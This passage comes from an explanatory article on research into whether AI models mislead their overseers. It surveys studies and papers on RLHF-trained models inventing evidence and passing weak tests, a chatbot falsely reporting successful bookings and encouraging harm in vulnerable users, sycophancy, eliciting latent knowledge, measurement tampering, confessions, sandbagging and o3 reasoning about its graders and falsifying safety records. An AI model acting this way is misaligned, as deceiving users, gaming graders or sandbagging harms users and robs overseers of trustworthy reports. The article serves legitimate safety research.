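| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
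| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but after training the invented evidence was more convincing and the arguments no longer contradicted themselves. Incorrect programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but it failed the evaluator's first test, as that model's incorrect programs typically did.

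The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they hadn't become lazier. Wen and colleagues also ran the same training with actual correctness as the score. Accuracy improved, and the models misled evaluators far less often when the models were wrong. This is good evidence that the flawed scores, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

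The programming result is the weaker of the two because it depends on ten people, the rise in their error rates was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.049), and the score ignored most of what makes a program correct. The reading result is harder to dismiss because Chatbot Arena is a widely used source of feedback. The study didn't establish whether evaluators with more time or expertise would have done better.

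### Training for users' approval

A model usually knows nothing about the paid evaluator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that evaluators tend to share. It can learn much more about a user from their messages. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that had already undergone safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models.

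In one scenario, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip. In other scenarios, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence if the user wanted encouragement, and to agree with extreme political views.

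Most people probably wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction, so the researchers repeated the therapy scenario with a mix of users, only 2% of whom would give good ratings for harmful encouragement. Background information hinted that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the background information didn't mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

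Two obvious safeguards worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but it improved the chatbot's results on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot scored no differently from the original model on those tests. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, this stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from making them instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

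The study's weak point is that all its users were simulated, and the researchers decided how those users would rate each kind of answer. It shows that training will teach a model to find and exploit a small group of susceptible users if one exists, but it doesn't measure how many real people reward a chatbot for harming them.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Both experiments used models that are small and old by current standards. The clearest sign that the problem extends to larger models and real users came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users excessively, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. Flattery is a milder fault than inventing a booking, but this update had already reached the public.

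*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined how training a model for immediate user satisfaction affects its claims. Llama-3-8B acted as a shopping assistant for customers who asked for a particular feature but could see only each product's price. The assistant was told that the cheapest product had the feature, told that it lacked the feature, or not told either way.

Before training, the assistant claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8% of the cases where it didn't, and in 20.9% of those where the information was missing. Training raised these figures to 67.9% and 84.5%. Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from its answer probabilities on separate multiple-choice questions. These beliefs changed less than its claims did. The researchers conclude that the model hadn't become much more confused about the truth, but had become less committed to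 reporting it.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. In its idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(λ*r*), where *r* is the answer's score and λ is the strength of the optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time before training, and the grader scores agreeing answers 1 point higher than corrections, agreement rises to 40% at λ = 1 and 65% at λ = 2. If the grader instead scores corrections 1 point higher, agreement falls to 8% at λ = 1.

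Under weak optimisation, agreement with false beliefs rises only if the grader scores agreeing answers higher on average than corrections. The rise is also smaller for a model that rarely agrees with false beliefs to begin with. One that starts at 1% reaches only 2.7% at λ = 1. Under strong optimisation, a low average score for agreeing answers is less reassuring, because a few of them with extremely high scores can outweigh everything else.

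Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in scores to bias in the human comparisons. Such gaps were common in their experiments and predicted whether agreement rose or fell. They propose penalising agreement just enough to stop training from increasing it. The penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but it only preserves the original model's level of agreement with false beliefs, which may already be too high.

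### Selected habits and planned deception

A model can learn to mislead people because training reinforced misleading outputs that scored well. A planning agent that misleads people does so because it expects their false belief to help it achieve its objective. Only the second case is deception in the sense used so far, which requires intention. Deceptive inflation does not meet this requirement, because Lang and colleagues define it only by how a policy's errors and judged value compare with those of another policy.

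In 2023, Ward and colleagues proposed a definition of deception that includes a test for intention. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) explains that an agent intends an outcome if the outcome gives it sufficient reason to choose its policy over an alternative. If the outcome were guaranteed, the alternative would be at least as good for the agent. For example, suppose a player who may be strong or weak always defends, because the opponent attacks anyone who retreats. The player intends to prevent the attack, because if the opponent were certain not to attack, the player would still defend when strong but would retreat when weak.

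To apply this to the assistant that hides its errors, suppose that hiding them takes a little effort and that the overseer will conclude the assistant never tried CUDA, whatever the log contains. An assistant that hid errors to create this belief would stop, but one that had only acquired the habit would continue. If developers retrained the assistant under these conditions, the habit would disappear too, because hiding errors would no longer improve its score. The training process and the model together can therefore pass a test for intention that the finished model fails by itself.

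The theorem on partial observation identifies which policies look best, but it doesn't distinguish a policy that is a lookup table from one that results from careful planning.

Wen and colleagues showed that training can select for misleading answers, because their scores favoured convincing ones. They didn't test whether a trained model would argue differently if the evaluator were sure to agree. The model's programs did pass tests it had never seen, but a habit of handling simple cases would be enough to explain this, since simple tests resemble one another. The result therefore doesn't show that the model predicted what evaluators would try.

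The results of Williams and colleagues come closer to planned deception. The chatbot reports a successful booking despite having received an error message, and in the therapy scenario it adapts to the user. Still, training could have produced a habit of agreeing with users who sound dependent. The researchers also asked a trained chatbot to reason in writing before it answered. It almost always justified its harmful answers as good for the user, and quite often its reasoning endorsed manipulating users, supposedly for their own good. In rare cases it stated harmful motives outright. The researchers didn't treat this as proof of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer. They had also never trained the chatbot on written reasoning, so it may have been producing justifications for a habit it had already learned.

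In the shopping experiment, the assistant made claims that its own multiple-choice answers gave it reason to doubt, but nobody tested whether it made them *because* customers would believe them. The experiment is therefore evidence about the assistant's beliefs but not its intentions. The mathematical result on agreement with false beliefs follows from reweighting answers by their scores, so it involves only selection, not intention.

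Some researchers prefer a definition of deception that leaves out intention. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) counts a signal as deceptive if it leads the receiver to a belief at odds with the sender's, and the receiver then acts rationally on that belief in a way that benefits the sender. The false booking confirmations are therefore deception whether or not the chatbot planned them. This definition is a reasonable way to describe the harm to users, but the difference between a plan and a habit still matters for predicting what a system will do with a new overseer, because a habit will carry over only if it generalises from training.

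### Correcting for what the overseer believed

Developers could keep the flawed feedback and interpret it better. In an early experiment, evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a successful grasp. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, point out that if developers know the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can still infer from the approval that the evaluators value grasping. Developers can then reward grasping instead of the pose that resembles it.

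Lang and colleagues worked out in 2024 what developers can learn from an overseer's choices if they know exactly how likely the overseer considers each possible course of events, given each observation. Developers can then infer the average value, weighted by those probabilities, of the courses of events that could have produced each observation. Sometimes only one set of true values fits these averages, and developers can recover it. Otherwise, some ambiguity remains that more feedback of the same kind cannot remove.

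In the CUDA example, the overseer's choices still fit more than one set of point values. A successful installation is worth 11 points in total and produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. Suppose the overseer considers these two cases equally likely. Values of 1 for success with errors visible and 21 for success with errors suppressed also average 11, so they fit the overseer's choices just as well. An assistant trained on those values would suppress errors every time.

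In simulations of four small settings, ordinary RLHF always chose a bad policy. Accounting for the overseer's beliefs led to the best policy in all but the CUDA example with even odds. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that ambiguity would remain in that setting. They also constructed a case where some values that fit the feedback lead to worse results than ignoring the overseer's beliefs.

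Developers will never know anyone's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if the correct beliefs would leave no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. How small depends on the situation, as an extension of the CUDA example shows. Suppose developers already know every value except that of a hidden failure, whose true value is −5. The overseer's suspicion is 50%, so the overseer judges a log that doesn't mention CUDA to be worth −2. If developers assume the correct suspicion, they infer −5 for a hidden failure. If they assume 60%, they infer −4, the same as for a visible failure. Above 60%, they infer that the overseer prefers hidden failures to visible ones, and training again rewards hiding errors.

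In this example, the correction fails once developers overestimate the overseer's suspicion by more than a fifth. If the overseer's suspicion is only 5%, their estimate can be at most one percentage point too high. An agent trained on corrected feedback also gains wherever the belief model is wrong in its favour, so a long search will tend to find those errors, just as it finds overrated plans.

Lang and Forré try to make the method more realistic. People don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events in a computer, so the paper describes a belief as a list of features the overseer thinks are present, each with a strength. The overseer's judgement is the sum of these strengths, weighted by how much the overseer values each feature. The ambiguity disappears if the overseer's beliefs, across all observations, vary enough to cover the combinations of features that can occur.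 For example, suppose an overseer always believes that tidy reports come with correct work. Their feedback shows only the combined value of tidiness and correctness, so developers can't tell whether a tidy report on incorrect work is any good. They would need feedback on cases where the overseer believes one feature is present without the other.

Lang and Forré also show that developers don't need the overseer's exact belief model. A more flexible model is enough if it can represent every set of values and judgements that the true one allows, and leaves no ambiguity itself. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, provided those representations translate linearly into the concepts the overseer uses. The proposal is theoretical. A more flexible model is also harder to determine from feedback, because it allows more explanations of the same judgements.

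Lang and colleagues suggest two alternatives that depend less on modelling the overseer. Developers could pay for complete observations of some of the agent's work and combine them with cheaper, partial ones. They could also let the overseer question the agent about anything missing from the log, but developers would then need a way to get truthful answers from an agent whose training may have rewarded misleading ones.

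## Can the overseer ask the AI what it knows?

An agent often has information that its overseer lacks, so the overseer could try asking for it. Taylor and colleagues use the term *informed oversight* for the research problem of training a system to take actions that its overseer can accurately assess. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, suggested that the agent produce both an action and a report that helps the overseer judge the action.

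The standard example is a story-writing system that plagiarises. If it rewords each sentence of an existing novel by a simple rule, a text search won't find the copying. A person could spot it by comparing the two books, but wouldn't know which book to check, so even an overseer far cleverer than the system may miss it. Hidden messages can be even harder to find. In a talk published by MIRI, Taylor noted that the time needed to detect a message may grow exponentially even when hiding one is fairly quick.

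For the novel, the report could list the works the novel draws on, so the overseer would have only a few comparisons to make. Getting an accurate list is difficult. Christiano considered scoring the agent on the overseer's rating of the action plus a measure of how informative the report is. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders says this approach is weakest when a good explanation lowers the rating.

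Suppose an original novel earns 6 points, a copied one earns 9 if the overseer doesn't notice and 0 otherwise, and an informative report adds 4. If a perfect instrument measured informativeness, an original novel with a true report would earn 10, a copied novel with a false report 9, and a copied novel with a true report 4. The agent would then write its own novel. But usually the overseer has to judge the report too, and can't tell that it is incomplete without already knowing about the missing book. A tidy list of minor allusions then gets the full 4 points, so copying earns 13 and writing an original novel earns only 10. Making the report worth 40 points doesn't help, because it adds the same amount to both totals.

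It is also unclear what the agent's report should contain. A list of sources would expose plagiarism, but not a hidden message or a kind of offence that nobody had thought of. A wiki entry titled *informed oversight* considers letting the overseer see the agent's thought processes, which would give the overseer all the information the agent has. The overseer would then need to understand how those thoughts are organised.

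### The guarded vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, made this problem more precise. They imagine an AI that runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The AI's world model, called the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted videos look good to human judges.

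Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. The search may find one that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera, and people will approve it for the same reason that the overseer in the CUDA example approved a clean log. Yet the predictor could hardly forecast the footage correctly without representing the tampering somewhere. Information that the predictor uses but the video doesn't show is called its latent knowledge.

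To get at this information, developers could add a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They can train it only on scenes where people are sure what happened, such as when a weak AI runs the vault. They hope it will answer just as honestly about scenes that people can't follow.

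At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* instead works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

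| Scene | In the training data? | What a person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Yes | Diamond is there | There | There |
| A robber carries the diamond out in view of the camera | Yes | Diamond is gone | Gone | Gone |
| A robber clumsily covers the lens with a photo and takes the diamond | Yes | Diamond is gone | Gone | Gone |
| A robber leaves a perfect fake | No | Diamond is there | Gone | There |

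Training does not favour either reporter in the first three rows. But if people make mistakes in their labels, it favours the simulator. Suppose they label 1,000 scenes and get five wrong in a predictable way. The simulator can match all 1,000 labels, but an accurate translator matches only 995.

The simulator needs a model of the overseer, which puts it at step two of the argument about the ledger. It has to represent what people notice in a video and what they infer from it, whereas the translator only has to represent what people mean by words like "diamond" and "room". Training can produce a model of the overseer without anyone asking for one, because the labels are human judgements. If it does, plans that fool people watching the video will also go undetected when they question the AI.

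### Fixes that fail in the worst case

Christiano and colleagues test each proposed fix by looking for a case where it would produce the wrong reporter. The case only has to be possible, because they want a method that works however capable the AI becomes. They mostly assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables whose arrows show which variables depend on which.

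One fix is to take labels from somebody who knows more than the viewer. A person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the scene truthfully. Suppose the camera has 100 flaws that a person could discover. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. A viewer thinks of three others, sees no sign of them, and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates this viewer gets the answer wrong, while the translator gets it right.

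The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more patient viewer who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter does as well as the translator in training but fails when the AI exploits a flaw that depends on physics no person understands. Other AI systems could teach people the physics. But training them to explain everything the predictor has learned might take far more computing power than training the predictor did, and few developers would pay for that.

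Developers could also penalise complex reporters. This might select the translator over the human simulator, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator only has to map the predictor's concepts to ours. But the translator becomes more complex as those concepts get further from ours. Suppose the simulator has a complexity of 50, and the translator has a complexity of 10 if the predictor represents the world as objects, 30 if it uses molecules and 80 if it uses fields. The penalty selects the translator in the first two cases and the simulator in the third. Christiano and colleagues concede that this series of physical theories is unrealistic, but they think translation could be complex for existing neural networks too.

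A cleverer proposal would penalise reporters for using results that the predictor computes late. The predicted video comes last, so a reporter that relies on it is suspect. This can fail if a careful robber first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it can compute whether the robber will take it. A reporter that outputs "safe" as soon as it finds that *either* the diamond will be safe *or* people will think so can therefore finish before the honest reporter.

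They were more hopeful about penalising computing time. The translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made, while the simulator has to make its own. They couldn't rule out that some training set would make this advantage decisive.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use causal influence diagrams to prove theorems instead of searching for counterexamples. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. An agent that knows and can infer enough is truthful exactly when it is honest, so rewarding correct answers seems a reasonable way to teach honesty. Their version of the human simulator is the *evaluation simulator*, which gives whatever answer the overseer or grader believes.

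If the overseer makes learnable mistakes in training, every agent that always maximises its score is an evaluation simulator. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since such an agent gets the highest score by repeating the overseer's mistakes. The second theorem covers an overseer who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In that case, training may produce the evaluation simulator if the method does not favour any one of the agents that score equally well.

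The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens. Real training methods find some solutions more easily than others, and nobody has shown which of the two reporters they find more easily. The theorem does show that rewarding the agent's answers can't by itself guarantee honesty, but it leaves open methods that use something else, such as the agent's internal activity. The theorem also assumes that people and the agent describe the world using the same variables. Without that assumption, it may not be clear what an honest answer is.

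### An early test with fake diamonds

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built a small version of the vault for *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. The vault is a Python list that contains a diamond, and short pieces of code play the robber and the protector. Three measurements check whether the contents are as shiny as a diamond, whether they are as hard as one, and whether they print the word "Diamond". Code can fake these measurements, for example by leaving a hard rock behind or by rewriting the function that prints the contents.

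The training data included 5,000 trusted examples, in which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In a tenth of the untrusted examples, all three measurements indicated that the diamond was present when it was gone. The task was to tell these fakes from real successes without the true answers for the untrusted examples. The researchers scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

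They made three more datasets, including one of stories about an AI with a profit target, which sometimes forges bank records instead of making money. On the stories, a detector trained only on trusted examples did worse than guessing and tended to rate the fakes higher than the real profits. The simplest hope for the reporter was that honesty about easy cases would carry over to hard ones, but it didn't on these stories. A model trained on the true answers was close to perfect, so the model was able to learn the distinction.

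The best method for the stories used failed tampering. When some measurements indicate success and others don't, something has probably interfered with them. The researchers trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise such cases, and hoped it would also detect tampering that fooled every measurement. It did better than the simple methods but was far from perfect. It also needs examples of failed tampering to train on, and a careful agent may not produce any.

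A fourth dataset contained programs that pass their tests but are wrong. On this dataset, no method closed much of the gap between the simple detectors and a detector trained on true answers. The models predicted even the test results poorly, with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.97 for the vault's measurements, so they may have had little latent knowledge to find. All the models were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters. The researchers had written the tampering into the data, and none of the models had learned to tamper.

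### Training a model to confess

More recent work returns to the idea of a report but scores it separately from the action. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that answers a user and then, on request, writes a "confession". In it, the model lists the instructions that its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the answer's score. In the earlier example, the agent would keep its 9 points for the copied novel and also earn the 4 points for admitting that it copied.

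OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. As worded, this figure is a share of all answers, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. It would be 8.8% if half the answers broke the instructions, and 22% if a fifth did. OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to confusion, for example when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

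One experiment used the same weak grader to score both the model's answers and its confessions. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. The grader increasingly accepted these answers. But the confessions became more honest, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure.

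*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that cheats on a task may still confess honestly. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution, so it does better by faking. If a false confession would also fool the grader half the time, the model does better by confessing truthfully as long as the grader accepts true confessions more than half the time. A true confession should be easy to verify, because the model can show exactly how it cheated, and the grader then has one thing to check instead of everything that might be wrong.

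The same is true of the novel. If the model confesses and names the copied book, the grader can check this with one comparison and will almost always accept the confession, so the model scores better by confessing even if a denial would succeed 99% of the time. The argument is weaker for the flaw that depends on unknown physics. If the grader accepts the true explanation 90% of the time, because it can't always follow it, and accepts "nothing went wrong" 99% of the time, the model scores better by keeping quiet. It could also admit to a small, easily checked fault instead. Confessions should therefore work best on misbehaviour that is obvious once someone points it out, and the published tests mostly cover misbehaviour of this kind.

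In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues found one type of omission that looks more serious than confusion. After a somewhat improved version of the training, the model became more likely in most tests to state plainly that it had misbehaved. The exception was a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), in which the model reads that developers won't deploy it if it scores above 50%. It often admitted to submitting wrong answers without saying it did so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues call most of these cases borderline, but the motive may matter more to an overseer than the wrong answers.

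They also warn that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about but leave out what nobody thought to ask, which was the difficulty with the list of sources. A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, can reveal such things by accident. In many of their preliminary tests, a monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, though adding confessions helped in some. Some of the preliminary tests didn't suit confessions perfectly, because they measured how much a hint or a bias had influenced the model rather than whether it had done anything wrong.

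Scoring confessions separately removes the immediate penalty for honesty, but developers want confessions to find and fix faults. An agent with goals beyond the current task could therefore still lose by confessing, for the reason Taylor and colleagues gave for hiding a defective objective. These experiments don't test whether agents withhold confessions for that reason.

### Reading the model's internal activity

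A model's account of itself can also be wrong when the model has nothing to gain. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) describes a test in which researchers altered the answers of 19 language models while the models were writing them. In every model, the text after the change became more surprising, as measured by the model's own probabilities, but almost no model reported tampering. When a model mentioned the oddity, it attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. Surprise is weak evidence that a model knows about the tampering, since any strange word can cause it. Still, the gap between surprise and reporting suggests that rewarding honesty may not be enough if the information never reaches the part of the model that writes the report.

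Researchers have therefore tried to extract information without relying on the model's willingness or ability to report it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared nowhere in the training data or the prompt. They could recover it both from the model's internal activity and from its outputs alone.

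In a later study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) used secrets that were more like latent knowledge in ordinary use. They trained three families of models to act on a fact while denying knowledge of it. One model, for example, wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's sex. In all settings, the most effective methods were to write the opening words of a reply and let the model continue, which revealed the secret without looking inside the model. In both studies, the researchers had planted the secret and could check the answer. An overseer who suspects a fake diamond usually can't check, and may not know that there is a secret to look for.

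*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares several of these approaches directly. Its method trains the same model in a second role, as an observer that answers questions about the assistant, and rewards answers that match what the assistant did. The researchers tested it with Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on five kinds of oversight task held out of training.

| Method | Mean AUROC | Pairs ranked in the wrong order |
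|---|---|---|
| Trained observer | 0.907 | 9.3% |
| Training the assistant to be honest | 0.864 | 13.6% |
| Another model reads the transcript | 0.828 | 17.2% |
| Activation oracle (a model trained to interpret internal activity) | 0.796 | 20.4% |

The observer performed best, and training it also made the assistant easier for every other method to monitor, on average. Activation oracles performed worst. They receive internal activity without the full context, and they tend to make things up. Even the observer ranked a bad case and a good one in the wrong order in about one of every eleven pairs.

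The observer had learned something more general than how to pass its training questions, since the five tasks were new to it. But its training rewarded only answers that researchers could verify, and they could measure its accuracy only on questions whose answers they knew. On those questions, an observer that reports what the assistant did would give the same answers as one that predicts the result of the researchers' check.

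## Do current AI systems act on what they believe about their graders?

Training a model with rewards doesn't necessarily make it pursue rewards, or even represent them. Turner (2022) argued this in *Reward is not the optimization target*, against a common expectation that a very capable agent would try to maximise the reward it was trained on. The training algorithm uses the reward to select which of the computations behind an action to strengthen, and this can happen without the agent coming to care about the reward.

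In Turner's example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. The AI's network is processing information about trash at the time, so training strengthens its tendencies to recognise trash, pick it up and put it away. The AI may later work out that the button triggers the training, but Turner doesn't expect it to seize the button, because training has never strengthened any thoughts about the button. The AI might even have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the AI to press buttons instead of putting trash away.

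One reply is that training selects for high reward, so it should eventually produce an agent that seeks reward. Turner points out that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent is rewarded for going to a trash can, and the can is the only red object around, training also selects for going to red objects. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people have other goals.

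Ringer (2022) makes the same point in *Models Don't "Get Reward"* by describing what the training software does. The model acts, a separate program calculates the reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the model to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The model never receives the reward. Ringer compares this to breeding dogs that sit on command, rather than giving a dog a biscuit each time it sits. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent kept going right.

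Ringer therefore distinguishes planned deception from misleading habits. Training on human feedback can select for misleading habits even in a model without goals. A model would plan to deceive people only if training had also led it to pursue a goal, such as something closely related to its score.

Turner's argument concerns common training methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly. It doesn't apply to an agent designed to plan for maximum reward, like the standard agent in the rocks-and-diamonds grid. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an internet forum, cites the writer gwern as arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

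Turner also hadn't analysed training that starts from a language model, which is now the most important case. A language model's pretraining text includes discussion of rewards and graders, so the model may already have the thoughts that reinforcement learning would need to strengthen. Turner accepted that varied training might favour such thoughts, because thinking about reward can help with every task, while knowing how to solve mazes helps only with mazes. The objection shows that reward-seeking isn't inevitable, but only experiments can show whether it happens.

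### Evidence that could tell the difference

Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers a reward without a completed task to a completed task without a reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) study a less extreme property. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and chooses actions according to what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model may also care about other things, and it may seek reward in programming tasks, for example, but not in casual conversation.

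A high score doesn't show that a model is seeking reward, because a model that does what its developers want also scores well whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Cheating doesn't show it either, because a model that always disables difficult software tests may have learned this as a habit, without any idea of who or what is checking.

The most informative evidence comes from changing what the model believes about the grader. Suppose a model believes its grader rewards finished tasks, then comes to believe the grader rewards honest reports of failure. A model that finishes tasks out of habit will carry on as before, but a reward-seeker will change its behaviour. Ward and colleagues proposed the same kind of test for intention.

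A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence, because a model can mention its grader without acting on the thought, or act on the thought without writing it down. But written reasoning is much easier to collect, and it provided the first signs that something had changed during training.

### What o3 wrote about being graded

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), published by OpenAI, examines checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's o3 model. They come from a stage of reinforcement learning that aimed to make o3 more capable, before any safety training. Metagaming here means a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario it has been given. Such reasoning counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong about how it is being graded or hasn't decided whether it is in a test.

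o3 wrote that it was in an alignment test in 2% of such tests at the start of this stage and 20.6% at the end, although the training included no alignment tasks. It never wrote this on tests of its engineering ability. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test.

In one test, o3 fills in a private survey that will affect what it is later allowed to do. It must then give a copy to a safety board, which will deny it upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. Over training, o3 reasoned more about oversight and considered more theories about what the test rewarded, but its rate of misaligned actions, such as giving the board a false copy, fluctuated with no significant net change. In many of the other alignment tests, the rate rose or stayed high.

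A model can recognise a test but misjudge what the test rewards. For example, it might correctly conclude that someone is testing its alignment, but wrongly assume that the best answer is to obey every instruction.

The model's reasoning about the evaluation responded to incentives. In a sandbagging test like the one used on confessions, where a high score would block deployment, this reasoning increased significantly over training. It didn't in a version where a *low* score would block deployment, giving the model no reason to do badly. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming, since it also occurred in a test where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

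Later alignment training had mixed effects. The researchers compared the last checkpoint from this stage with the o3 that OpenAI released:

- On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.
- In the sandbagging test, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.
- In a test that pressures the model to falsify safety records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

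Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't tell whether the apparent success of the last result meant that the model had started behaving well for better reasons or had only stopped writing about its grader. Even before alignment training, its reasoning was becoming harder to follow. It increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it, and the researchers found these terms only after a lot of manual reading.

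In ordinary use, metagaming was rare. In samples of real use, a monitor flagged it and human reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations with OpenAI's coding agent inside the company and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies to the public. The two rates came from different models and aren't comparable. They also include only metagaming that the models wrote down and the monitor noticed. Still, they suggest that results from test scenarios greatly overstate how often models openly discuss grading in everyday work.

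### Two copies of a model with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, did more than read the model's reasoning. The simplest experiment would be to tell a model what its grader rewards and watch what it does, and this sometimes works. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the project, describes a late o3 checkpoint that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a "grader" rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But a model may disbelieve such a statement or recognise it as a test. When GPT-5.5 read that its grader and its users wanted different styles of code, it treated the contrast as a test and used the style the users wanted.

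The researchers therefore implanted the beliefs by training. They wrote descriptions of fictional worlds, such as one in which OpenAI's grader rewards one style of code. A language model turned each description into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers, and the researchers trained the model under study on them. The documents described what people and graders preferred but never how an AI behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

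Implanting only a belief about the grader doesn't work well, because a model that reads that the grader likes a certain style might infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please users. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference. It read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must want to follow the law, and changed how it wrote code.

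To prevent this, the researchers gave the grader and another party opposite preferences. They trained two copies of each model, with the preferences reversed in the second copy. If *f* is some behaviour, the measure of reward-seeking is

rate of *f* when the grader wants *f* and the other party doesn't − rate of *f* when the other party wants *f* and the grader doesn't.

The most striking experiment tested whether a model would break a promise. The model had a coding task that it could finish only with a forbidden editing tool, and it had to promise a supervisor not to use the tool. Copy A had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Copy B had learned the reverse. The table shows the results for two o3 checkpoints and what three idealised models would do.

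| Model | Copy A: grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Copy B: grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Has a habit of finishing tasks | Breaks the promise | Breaks the promise |
| Does what the leadership wants | Keeps the promise | Breaks the promise |
| Does what the grader rewards | Breaks the promise | Keeps the promise |
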